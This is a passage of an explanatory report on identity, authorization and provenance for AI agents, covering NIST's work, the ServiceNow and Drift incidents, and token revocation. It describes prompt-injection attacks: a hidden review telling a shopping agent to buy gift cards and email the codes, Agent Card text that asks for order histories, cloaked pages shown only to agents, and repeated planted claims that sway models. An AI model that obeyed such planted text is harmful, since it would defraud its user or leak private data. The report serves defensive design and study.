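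Valid credentials could also come from different purchases, so the shop should check that the token and the mandate refer to the same user, that the agent named in the token belongs to Errand, and that the cart is the one it offered. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign additional headers, so Errand could include a hash of the mandate in a signed header to tie the web request to the purchase. The draft does not define such a header, so the shop and Errand would have to agree on its meaning.

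If the purchase goes wrong, the law offers less help than the cryptography might suggest. The payments lawyer Judie Rinearson, quoted in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, says that protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card rules. Existing law covers delegation, but it was written with human representatives in mind.

### Gaps in the standards

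The toner purchase involves one agent acting for one user. Suppose Errand's agent passes part of the job to a price-comparison agent, which hires a delivery agent. No agent in the chain should gain permissions that the user did not grant:

delivery agent's scope ⊆ comparison agent's scope ⊆ Errand's scope ⊆ the user's grant

Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets each service verify, back to the user, that no agent has more permissions than whoever delegated to it. No widely used token format carries a verifiable chain of delegation. Services also lack a common vocabulary for scopes, so they can't tell whether one company's "orders" permission is narrower than another's "purchasing". OAuth's token-exchange standard does allow a token to list earlier agents, but services must ignore those agents when deciding on access.

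This is one of five gaps in their review. The others are:

- Intent: a credential cannot show whether an agent is pursuing its user's goal or an attacker's.
- Identity integrity: hundreds of copies can present the same credential, for instance to swing a vote among agents.
- Governance: in the Gravitee survey, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of them.
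- Cost: researchers lack baseline measurements of what verification would cost across large numbers of agents.

Otsuka and colleagues conclude that engineering alone will not close these gaps. This seems too pessimistic for delegation chains, because standards bodies routinely agree on token formats and vocabularies. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes agent identification as a recurring theme at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, which included a session on delegation and traceability, so the work has at least begun. The intent gap is harder to close, since a better token format would not reveal why an agent made a request.

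### NIST's project

In the United States, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is working on how to apply existing identity standards to agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) opened the project in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, made up mostly of questions. They asked, for example, whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, and how to limit an agent's access when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. They also asked how to prevent prompt injection and how to reduce the damage afterwards.

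One of the paper's proposals links identity to the origin tracking that ROPE performs. NIST would record the provenance of prompts and other inputs so that a policy could consider an agent's sources before allowing an action. But the paper doesn't cover retrieval-augmented generation. It also excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, the kind the toner shop faces.

Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told a conference covered by Biometric Update that NIST had received around 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Identiverse's conference listing, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, puts the figure at over 600. Two industry coalitions sent a joint response, which Kotz describes in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. They wanted records that clearly separate what a person intended from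 what an agent did.

The August post drew on these responses. Besides password sharing, it criticises long-lived keys, overly broad access and agents that run under a user's own account on a local computer. It also warns against asking users for approval too often, because they learn to click "allow" without reading the requests.

NIST then published a summary of the feedback, which NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists on the project's resource hub. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) According to Galluzzo, respondents disagreed over whether to extend or replace existing standards, and the larger group preferred to extend them. The project will now cover consumer as well as business uses, which brings purchases like the toner order closer to its scope. In September, NIST (2026) also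 finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles for the project. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access and a log that it cannot alter. The system should keep what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try. NIST concedes that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. The NCCoE has yet to demonstrate the principles in working systems.

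### A valid agent with an injected instruction

Suppose a review on the toner shop's website contains hidden instructions for shopping agents to add three gift cards and email the codes to a stranger. Errand's agent reads the review and obeys. Its SPIFFE certificate is still valid, its token still names the right user and the right agent, and its web signature is correct because Errand's own software made it. These checks establish who is sending the request, so they don't detect that the injection changed what the agent was trying to do.

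Otsuka and colleagues call this puppeteering. It is the confused deputy problem, but with an agent that has stronger credentials. Secure hardware that confirms which program is running doesn't help, because the program has not changed. A fresh signature on each request doesn't help either, because a hijacked agent still has the key and will sign the attacker's request. DPoP and the similar proof tokens that an IETF working group is developing therefore stop someone who has stolen a token, but not someone who has hijacked the agent.

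Limits on the action are more useful. With an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, a token can permit "one toner cartridge, at most $80, from this shop", where an ordinary token might permit "purchases". The shop can then refuse the gift cards even though the agent's identity is valid. Another proposal, Transaction Tokens, would carry these details from one service to the next, so that a payment service several steps later could compare the request with the original task. Otsuka and colleagues also describe a policy language, MAPL, that specifies which tools an agent may use, in what order and under what conditions. Software at each tool checks calls against the policy and blocks forbidden ones before they run.

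Each of these works only if injected text can't influence the limits. If a hijacked agent writes the authorisation request itself, it will ask for permission to buy gift cards, and only an attentive user will stop it. ROPE's router avoids this because it receives no outside content. An intent mandate avoids it if the user signs the limits before the agent reads any web pages and the payment system then enforces them.

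A service can also ask the user to approve the specific action. The identity company iProov has released open-source software called HAPS to do this, which can require a live image of the user's face. iProov's Dominic Forrest told the conference that a passkey or password alone cannot show whether the person or the agent gave the approval. His company sells face verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the distinction is real. Approval offers little protection if the screen shows only "Approve purchase?" or if the user has already approved twenty other requests that day.

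Even a strictly enforced mandate leaves the agent some choice. If the user allows any shop to supply the toner for up to $80, a planted review can send the agent to the attacker's own shop, which sells useless cartridges for $79. The order stays within the limits and every signature is valid. The user could prevent this by naming the shop and the exact cartridge in the mandate, but she would then have to do most of the shopping herself.

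## How do design choices turn an identity system into an attack route?

Unlike the planted review in the toner example, some attacks exploit the identity system itself. A poor choice in how the system stores secrets, matches accounts, cancels tokens or publishes descriptions of agents can let an attacker in directly. Most of the remedies are well known, but they take time, cost money or make the system less convenient to use.

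### A shared secret and an email address

Large organisations use ServiceNow's software to run help desks and other office processes. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, accepts messages from outside programs such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. A fixed secret, which works like a password, is supposed to show that an approved program sent the message. A linking step then matches the sender to a ServiceNow user.

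In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported that both checks were weak in the connections ServiceNow had added for outside AI agents. Every customer's system came with the same secret. The linking step accepted an email address as proof of identity, without requiring multi-factor authentication (a further proof, such as a code from the user's phone). Anyone with the secret could therefore talk to any affected customer's chatbot as any user whose email address they knew.

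By Costello's account, the impersonation alone achieved little, because an attacker could message support staff in an administrator's name but couldn't see the replies. The AI agents made the flaw serious. An internal workflow could start any active agent that the impersonated user had permission to run, even if the customer had never connected that agent to a chat channel. ServiceNow also supplied every customer with an example agent that could create records in any table, and Costello used it to create a new administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation first, but the attacker could confirm as the impersonated administrator.

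ServiceNow received the report on 23 October 2025. On 30 October it updated most of the systems it hosts, according to the advisory quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. It also provided updates for customers who run their own systems. The flaw entered CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, on 12 January 2026. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail* lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 from ServiceNow but none from NIST.

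Red Hot Cyber reported that ServiceNow said it was not aware of any attacks on customers through this flaw. On 14 January, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also listed exploitation as "none" in an entry it added to the catalogue record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026). This is reassuring but not conclusive. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs don't show whether someone impersonated the user, so an investigator would have to look for indirect signs, such as an administrator's action from an unfamiliar IP address.

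AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The catalogue describes the flaw more cautiously, as letting an attacker do whatever the impersonated user is allowed to do. That still gives the attacker extensive access if the user is an administrator.

ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the example agent. A separate secret for each customer would limit a leak to that customer, but someone would then have to issue, store and replace thousands of secrets. Multi-factor authentication during linking would have stopped the impersonation even after a leak. This would add a step for users, which automatic linking was probably meant to avoid. Administrators also have to check that the linking script carries out the authentication check, because changing the setting alone doesn't make it do so. An agent working overnight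 has nobody to answer the prompt, so it would need a token that the user had approved earlier.

AppOmni also recommends reviewing agents before release and switching off unused ones. ServiceNow's management tool flags any agent that has been idle for 90 days. Some automation seems necessary, since Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of company systems that found 144 non-human identities for every human one. The main risk is switching off an agent that is needed only once a year.

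### Carrying on when a check fails

Systems can also grant too much access when there is no attacker. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a fault in a commercial AI platform that was supposed to confine each user's session to one shared workspace. When the platform failed to connect a session to its workspace, it used the user's general login instead, which gave access to more material. In a related fault, the platform reported that it had connected the session when it had not, so the user carried on without knowing that the workspace limits were missing.

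The engineers fixed the first fault by refusing the request whenever the connection to the workspace failed, which is known as failing closed. A brief fault in the identity system can then stop everyone's work, so designers may be tempted to let requests through. When a workspace contains other people's confidential files, stopping work is usually less harmful than risking their exposure.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

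Many companies put an AI chat agent called Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift held OAuth tokens for these companies' accounts with other services, including Salesforce, which stores sales records, so that it could pass on information from the chats. Salesloft, the company behind Drift, therefore had working credentials for many other companies' accounts.

Attackers first got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting site, between March and June 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google published its account of the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), on 26 August. Two days later, Google added that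 the theft also affected Drift's connections to other services, and advised customers to treat every token Drift held as potentially compromised.

Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to an earlier report from The Hacker News (2025). By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected.

The attackers succeeded because the tokens worked for whoever held them, and each token gave the thief whatever access the customer had granted to Drift. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's own platform, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the attackers tricked the chatbot with planted text.

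The customers could have limited the damage by granting less access. A token that lets a chatbot add a sales contact but not read existing ones is of little use to a data thief. However, broad permissions are easier for the developer, who would otherwise have to know in advance what the agent will need and might have to get new approval from every customer for each new feature.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* reports that Salesloft announced the problem on 20 August and said it had revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce. By then the attackers had been using the tokens for at least ten days. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that in its first alert, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two programs but did not say that anyone had stolen tokens. A customer could have followed that advice without realising they needed to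 check for stolen data.

### Tying a token to a key

DPoP, which ties a token to a private key, addresses this kind of theft. How much it would have helped in the Drift case depends on where the keys were:

| What the attacker has | Ordinary bearer token | Token tied to a key |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the token | Works until it expires or the issuer revokes it | Does not work |
| Copies of the token and the key | Works | Works |
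| Access to a server whose key is locked in hardware | Works anywhere | Works while the attacker can make the hardware sign |
| Control of the agent through an injected instruction | Works | Works |

If Drift had kept the keys beside the tokens, the attackers could have taken both. Storing the keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key but never releases it, would have forced the attackers to keep working through Drift's systems. That gives the defender a better chance of noticing the attack and a single place to cut off access.

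The agent's operator then has to protect a key as well as a token, and pay for the hardware if it uses any. Each request also needs a signature and a check. Adoption is the larger obstacle, because Drift could not have protected its tokens this way unless Salesforce and the other services had also checked the signatures. For a company that holds tokens for hundreds of customers, the effort seems well worth it.

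Developers can also keep credentials away from the language model. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal for agent credentials, recommends that the user's digital wallet send proof of identity straight to the service that needs it. The agent learns only whether the check passed. An injected instruction can't make the model reveal a credential it never received, but it can still make the agent misuse its access. This design needs a direct connection between the wallet and the service, which makes the system harder to build.

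### How long a stolen token works

A designer can also limit how much a thief gets out of a token by making it expire quickly or by allowing only a certain number of uses. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compares the two. Suppose the issuer revokes a token, but services go on accepting it until it expires. The number of calls that its holder can still make is then at most

calls per second × remaining lifetime in seconds

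With a use limit, the holder has to return to the issuer after n calls, and the issuer refuses to renew a revoked token. The holder can therefore make at most n calls after revocation, however fast they come.

If an agent makes 10 calls a second, a thief who copies its new five-minute token can make 3,000 calls at that speed before the token expires (10 × 300 seconds). At 1,000 calls a second, the thief can make 300,000. If the token is limited to 25 uses, the thief can make at most 25 calls at either speed.

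These figures hold only if the thief cannot renew the token. An attacker who has taken over the agent can renew it until somebody notices, which is why Parakhin counts calls from revocation and not from compromise. If the operator takes an hour to notice, the attacker has already made 36,000 calls. After revocation, the five-minute token allows up to 3,000 more, for a total of 39,000, and the use limit allows up to 25 more, for a total of 36,025. Noticing the attack ten minutes sooner would prevent 6,000 calls, about twice as many as the use limit does.

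Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, simulated four ways of withdrawing access. In one scenario, a single agent made 100 calls per tick, the simulator's unit of time. In another, ten agents at a bank delegated work along a chain and acted about once every two ticks.

| Method | Limit on calls after revocation | Fast agent | Banking agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell every token holder at once | Call rate × network delay | 500 | 14.9 |
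| Check with the issuer at intervals | Call rate × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 | 35.3 |
| Wait for the token to expire | Call rate × lifetime | 6,000 | 29.9 |
| Limit the number of uses | Number of uses | 50 | 32.3 |

The fast agent made 120 times as many unauthorised calls with the expiring token as with the use limit. That ratio follows from the settings, a 60-tick lifetime and a limit of 50 uses, so it doesn't show how the methods compare in general. Among the slower banking agents, the use limit did slightly worse than expiry. Parakhin also reports a 184-fold improvement in a third scenario, but that simulation ended after 300 ticks, long before the token's 3,000-tick lifetime was over.

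The simulations support use limits for agents that make many calls within a token's lifetime. Tallam cites the 120-fold figure as evidence for a broader claim than this supports, that time-based revocation is the wrong design for autonomous agents. For an agent that reliably makes 10 calls a second, a lifetime of 2.5 seconds would give the same protection as a limit of 25 uses. The advantage of a use limit is that the designer doesn't have to predict the agent's speed.

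Either way, the agent has to renew its token more often. Parakhin calculates that 2% of calls need a fresh check at a limit of 50 uses and 10% at a limit of 10, which implies 4% at 25. The agent in the example would renew its token every 2.5 seconds instead of every five minutes. If the issuer's server failed, the agent would stop working within 2.5 seconds.

In Parakhin's simulation, the agent keeps track of its own remaining uses of a token, but a thief's software would ignore the count. A real service would have to count the calls itself, and several services that accept the same token would have to share one count. That shared record adds delay and another part that can fail.

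A low use limit also doesn't make up for broad permissions, because some calls are more harmful than others. Twenty-five requests for a weather forecast do no damage, but a single request could export a customer database. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker could spend the remaining uses on the most damaging actions, and that revoking a token does not erase what an agent has already read.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* explains why revocation is difficult. If a service can check every part of a token by itself, it has no reason to contact the issuer and may never learn that the issuer has revoked the token. In the proposal, the service could ask a central server whether each token is still valid, or the issuer could limit token lifetimes to about five minutes. The issuer could also publish a cryptographic accumulator, a short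 value that lets a service check whether a token belongs to the current valid set. The service needs an up-to-date copy of that value, so this method, like the other two, adds some delay or extra traffic.

Designers also have to decide when to check permissions during a long task, and Tallam compares three options. A check at the start is simple but misses later changes. A check at each access catches them, but the task may then stop halfway and leave work to undo. A check before delivering the result keeps unauthorised information from the user, but it may waste all the computation that produced the result, and it comes too late if the agent has already sent a payment. It makes sense to rely on short-lived tokens for routine reading and to check with the issuer immediately before any payment, where an extra fraction of a second hardly matters.

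### Instructions in names and descriptions

An Agent Card describes what an agent can do, and under the Model Context Protocol each tool comes with a similar description. Language models read these descriptions to choose an agent or tool for a task. An attacker who writes one can therefore put text into the model's input before the agent opens a web page. That text may influence the agent even if the agent never uses the tool.

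Suppose a dishonest toner shop publishes an Agent Card. In the description of its sales agent, it asks visiting agents to include the customer's full order history so that it can check which cartridge fits. The request looks like ordinary documentation, so a scanner for injected commands may miss it. A shopping agent that follows the request gives away private information before the user has chosen a shop.

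Signing the card doesn't solve this. If the shop wrote the request into the card, the signature shows only that nobody has removed it.

Costello's earlier research on the feature that lets ServiceNow's agents find one another suggests that the danger is real. It showed that an attacker could trick an agent into recruiting a more powerful one for a malicious task. The malicious skills that PROVISO sometimes missed pose a related danger, since skills also contain text that an agent reads as guidance. Neither result shows how often commands hidden in Agent Cards succeed.

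The safest remedy is to keep a stranger's free text away from the model. Ordinary software can choose among agents by using fixed fields, such as a verified address and a standard code for each skill, and the operator can write its own descriptions of the tools it has approved. This takes work for every tool and removes much of the agent's flexibility, because it can no longer read about an unfamiliar service and decide to use it. A company with 20 tools can probably accept the extra work and lost flexibility, but an open marketplace with thousands can't.

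A less strict approach is to review each description once and store its hash. If the publisher later changes the text, the software blocks the tool until somebody reviews the new version. This stops an attacker from getting approval for a harmless description and replacing it afterwards. It also delays genuine updates, and it doesn't help if the reviewer misses a problem in the original.

Defences that use a language model during setup need the same caution. In ROPE, a model drafts the rules and a human reviews them. If a malicious tool's description led the model to mark a dangerous parameter as harmless, only the human review would catch the mistake.

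Descriptions can mislead people too. When an app asks for access to a user's account, the approval screen may show a name that the app's publisher chose. An attacker could call their program "Errand Shopping Assistant" even if Errand had nothing to do with it. Displaying the verified web address beside the name helps if the user looks at it and knows the right address.

### Pages that only agents see

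An agent that identifies itself also lets a website treat it differently. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes how a hostile site can do this by checking a visitor's fingerprint, the technical details that distinguish one browser or program from another. If the visitor appears to be an AI agent, the site sends a page containing hidden instructions, while a person who opens the same address gets a harmless page.

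This practice is called cloaking. The hostile version can be a completely different page, and it can include an instruction to finish the user's original task so that nothing seems wrong. Cloaking makes the attack harder to discover, though it doesn't make a model more likely to obey an instruction. A suspicious user who visits the page sees nothing unusual, and a security scanner detects nothing if the server classifies it as an ordinary browser.

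Web Bot Auth would in one respect make it easier to carry out the tailored attacks that Franklin and colleagues warned of, because its signature gives the operator's address. An attacker who had found wording that worked on Errand's agent could show it only to visitors with Errand's signature, so other companies' scanners would never receive it.

However, the attack in *A Whole New World* uses fingerprints to recognise agents, even if they don't identify themselves. An agent without a signature therefore avoids the attack only if the server fails to recognise it. A signature adds fairly little risk when the agent is already easy to recognise, and more when it closely resembles an ordinary browser.

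A shop can use an agent's signature to reject impostors, slow down one badly behaved operator without blocking the rest, and trace a disputed order. These are good reasons for an agent to identify itself when it logs in or buys something. They matter much less when it reads an unfamiliar page once, since the site may have no use for the signature except to choose which page to send the agent.

An operator could therefore have its agents sign requests only where a service needs to know who they are. But some honest sites will reject unsigned requests from automated visitors, so the agents will lose access to useful pages. Agents that don't sign may also seem to be evading a site's rules.

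An agent can also fetch a page twice, once as a declared agent and once as an ordinary browser, and compare the results. This doubles the traffic. Many differences will be harmless, because prices and advertisements change between visits and an honest site may offer agents a simpler version of a page. The second visit also requires the agent to pass as a person, which signed requests are meant to discourage.

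Errand could avoid that problem by sending its own security scanner with the same signature and browser settings as its shopping agents, which would make a test harder to distinguish from a real customer's visit. The scanner would cost money to run, and an attacker could still escape notice by serving the hostile page to only one visitor in a hundred.

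## Does verified origin make information more accurate, or only authentic?

Even an identity system with none of these weaknesses would establish only who sent something. Whether verifying the sender also makes an AI system's information more accurate depends on how reliable the sender is, how many forgeries carry the sender's name, and how often those forgeries are wrong.

### An invented news agency

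Suppose 95% of a news agency's reports are true. An AI system collects 100 items that bear the agency's name, but 30 are forgeries, and only 5% of forgeries are true. On average, 66.5 of the 70 genuine items and 1.5 of the 30 forgeries are true, so 68% of the collection is true. If software checks the signatures and discards the forgeries, accuracy rises to 95%.

The general rule is:

gain in accuracy = f × (r − q)

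Here f is the share of items that are forged, r is the source's accuracy and q is the accuracy of the forgeries. In the example, the gain is 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.27, or 27 percentage points. If only one item in 100 were forged, the gain would be less than one percentage point. The check could still be worthwhile where a single forgery, such as a forged invoice, can do serious damage.

The gain in accuracy shrinks if some forgeries pass the check. Suppose attackers sent 10 of the 30 forgeries from the agency's own hijacked account. Those 10 would have valid signatures, so 80 items would pass, of which 67, or about 84%, would be true.

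Suppose the name belongs to a website that nobody has assessed. The check confirms that the items come from that site, but they are only as accurate as the site is. If the site is right half the time, the check raises accuracy from 36.5% to 50%. If the site is right 5% of the time, the check doesn't improve accuracy, because the genuine items are as inaccurate as the forged ones. The system can't tell from the signature which of these cases it is in.

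The check removes nothing when a liar signs his claims under his own name. None of them are forged, so f and the gain are both zero. If 5% of his claims were true before the check, 5% are true afterwards, and all of them now have a valid signature. The same applies to the validly signed but misleading image manifests described earlier.

A verified name can improve accuracy over time, because it lets the system keep a record of how often each source is right. Suppose half of all unknown sites are right 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A claim from a new site then has a 50% chance of being true. If the system checks one claim independently and finds it correct, the chance that the site is reliable rises to 95%, and the chance that its next claim is true rises to 90.5%. Without signatures, a liar could put a reliable site's name on his claims and benefit from its record. Signatures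 don't stop him from telling the truth until a lie becomes profitable, or from starting again under a new name.

### How models respond to a source's name

These calculations assume that whoever uses the information gives each source the weight it deserves. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight language models weigh sources that contradict each other. The models, which anyone can download and run, came from four families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters.

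The researchers used fictional people, buildings, companies and events so that no model could have learned the facts in training. They made 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality or the location of a company's headquarters. They gave each model both tables and a question about that detail, and the model had to choose answer A or B. They also swapped the order of the tables, because many models favour an answer because of its position.

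They then added a source to each table. The sources were fictional too: a government office such as a town's civil registry, a local newspaper, a person with an ordinary name, or a social media account such as @GrantedMortal7505. They measured the effect as follows:

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

The model assigns a probability to answer A. If naming a newspaper as the source of A and a social media user as the source of answer B raises that probability from 50% to 65%, the model's preference for the newspaper is 15 percentage points.

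All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked "No source available", and 11 ranked both government and newspapers above both people and social media users. Overall, government ranked above newspapers. Newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers also had an advantage.

This ranking is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a source's type doesn't show how accurate it is. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper. A model that always ranked newspapers above individuals would choose *Pravda*. The experiment on models also couldn't show whether their preferences made them more accurate, because both versions of each invented fact were equally plausible.

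Asking a model which source it trusts is a poor substitute for testing which one it follows. When the researchers asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually gave the same ranking as their behaviour had shown, but more emphatically. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, a model named one source as more credible and followed the other when their facts conflicted.

Most models also chose an answer when they had no good basis for one. Given a third option, "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 assigned it an average probability of 20% or less when no sources were named. Naming the sources made little difference for most models.

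### Repetition outweighs the source

The preference for official sources was easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set a government office against social media users and presented the users' version in three ways:

| How the social media version appeared | Average shift from the original preference | Which version the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points | Social media |
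| Two identical tables from different accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table naming both accounts | 6.2 points | Government |

Adding a second account's name to the table made little difference to the models' answers, but adding a second copy of the table changed the answer even when it came from the same account. This is nearly the opposite of what a sensible reader would do, which is to give some weight to agreement between two independent sources and none to repetition by one source. People have a similar weakness, known as the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems more accurate if they have seen it before.

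This is a problem for systems that retrieve several passages at once, because an attacker who poisons the index can plant several copies of the same claim. The limit on passages per account described earlier would help if the software verified the accounts. The researchers acknowledge that removing exact duplicates would have worked in this experiment without identifying anyone. Copies in a real attack are harder to recognise because the attacker can reword them, and two honest newspapers may report the same fact in similar words.

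The simplest remedy was to tell the model to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore repetition. This weakened the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

Schuster and colleagues then retrained one of the smallest models, Gemma-3-4B. They kept an unchanged copy as the "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated. Training minimised this quantity:

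loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term keeps the student close to the original model on ordinary questions. The second penalises the student when a repeated table changes its answer.

The researchers combined this training with an instruction to consider the sources. When a government source faced a repeated table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The remedy also worked on government and social media sources, even though the training examples had included only newspapers and people. The researchers tried it on only one small model, with short tables and two possible answers.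 They don't know whether it would work in more realistic settings.

The source names in these experiments were all unverified plain text. The models preferred a table headed with the name of a government office, but an attacker can type that name too. A preference for official sources is therefore a weakness if the system accepts the source named in a document without checking it. Software that checks the source and removes false names before the model reads the document would address this.

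The experiment leaves it less clear how a model would respond to a label stating that software had verified the source. The label might strengthen the preference for official sources, or repetition might still outweigh it. The experiment tested models from 2024 and 2025 without step-by-step reasoning, which newer models often use and which might help them detect that a second table adds nothing.

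### Readers who mistake a damaged record for a false picture

People can misread a provenance label even when the software behind it works correctly. In an early test, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and United Kingdom an imitation Twitter feed (*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*). Participants used five-point scales to rate how much they trusted each image or video and how far they agreed with a claim about it. They then rated the same posts with provenance information modelled on C2PA's design, which they could open to see who had signed the file and how it had been edited.

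The researchers knew which claims were true, so they could also measure whether participants moved towards the truth:

correction = |first rating − correct rating| − |second rating − correct rating|

A positive result means that the second rating was closer to the correct one. For images deceptively combined from several sources, the correction was 0.92 points on lifestyle topics and 0.82 on national ones. This is good evidence that an editing history can expose a fake, but all the combined images in the study were deceptive, so a participant who distrusted every combined image would have done just as well. Participants might have lost as much trust in an honest combined image, such as a newspaper graphic.

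About half the participants saw some posts whose provenance record was marked as incomplete or invalid. The table shows how much agreement with the claims changed after participants saw the records:

| State of the provenance record | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Normal on every post in the feed | +0.02 | −0.35 |
| Normal, in a feed with faulty records | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 |
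| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 |

Faulty records made people doubt true claims as well as false ones. The rows contain different posts, so part of the variation may come from the posts themselves. But even for the same genuine news image, agreement with its true claim was 1.16 points lower with an invalid record than with a normal one.

Feng and colleagues conclude that people confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture. One participant suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source". Yet participants rated their understanding of the display at 4.1 out of 5. Genuine files can lose their records or fail validation, as the Arizona election image did. A display that makes people doubt such files could make their beliefs less accurate, even if every warning about the record is correct.

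### Labels that change trust

Later experiments often measured trust without testing whether participants judged anything correctly. In the largest, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries* (2026), Trattner, Forstner and colleagues surveyed 6,114 people in Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant saw short previews of articles from a widely trusted news outlet and a less trusted one, such as the BBC and *The Sun*. The previews had no label, a small Content Credentials logo, a label with the image's source and date, or a full label that also described verification and editing.

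Compared with no label, the logo raised trust in the outlet by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, the medium label by 0.29 and the full label by 0.50. Participants' ratings of the images as fair, accurate and unbiased also rose, by 0.77 points with the full label. The less trusted outlets gained slightly more trust, with each step up in detail adding about 0.05 points to their gain.

Trattner and colleagues suggest that news organisations can use such labels to counter AI-generated disinformation. Their results don't support that claim, because the experiment contained no AI-generated images and participants didn't have to separate true reports from false ones. Whether an extra half-point of trust is useful or harmful depends on whether the outlet deserves it, which the experiment can't show.

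This problem is more serious because trust rose in response to label details that nobody had verified. The researchers generated details about an image when the real ones were unavailable, and they used the same placeholder text about editing throughout. A dishonest outlet could presumably get a similar increase in trust by displaying an equally detailed label, unless the reader's own software checked the manifest and controlled the display.

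Labelling an image can increase trust in the article around it. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System* (2025), Forstner, Lysova and colleagues gave 202 people a news site to browse. Some saw no labels, some saw a simplified C2PA label, and some saw a score modelled on the nutrition grades on European food packages. Each label described only the image, but all of them significantly increased trust in the article. None significantly increased trust in the image itself.

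In a multiple-choice question afterwards, 44% said that the label showed how trustworthy the article was. The true rate of misunderstanding was probably higher, because Forstner and colleagues accepted "how trustworthy the image is" as a correct answer. A C2PA record shows where an image came from and how it was edited, but doesn't establish whether it is trustworthy. Only 2% to 6% of participants, depending on the label, clicked to read an explanation.

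Labels that disclose the use of AI tend to reduce trust. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed an article about universal basic income to a nationally representative sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone read the same text, but half also saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced interest in the policy but did not significantly change support for it. The survey took place in mid-2024, when many participants knew little about generative AI. Those who first read a short explanation of it reacted less strongly to the note.

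Wang and colleagues used a better sample than most studies of labels, but they measured perceived accuracy and had no true and false versions of the article to compare. Lower belief in the article therefore wouldn't show that readers were judging it better.

### Labels and correct judgement

To measure how well people judge whether claims are true, an experiment needs both true and false claims, and the researchers must know which are which. For *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,354 people in the European Union and the United States in April 2025. Each participant judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. The posts paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images, with six posts for each combination.

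One group saw no labels. A second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI-generated image, and a third saw labels of which a third were wrong. The researchers compared the first group with the other two together:

| Image | Claim | Effect of labels on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | More correct answers |
| AI-generated | True | Fewer correct answers |
| Human-made | False | Fewer correct answers |
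| Human-made | True | No detectable change |

The labels helped only slightly with the posts that lawmakers worry about most, which are false claims with AI-generated images. Participants rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. The labels also led participants to reject more true claims that came with AI-generated images and accept more false claims that came with ordinary photographs. They seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

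Percentages of correct answers can mislead, because someone who rejects every claim will catch all the false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues therefore also calculated sensitivity, which measures how well a person separates true claims from false ones:

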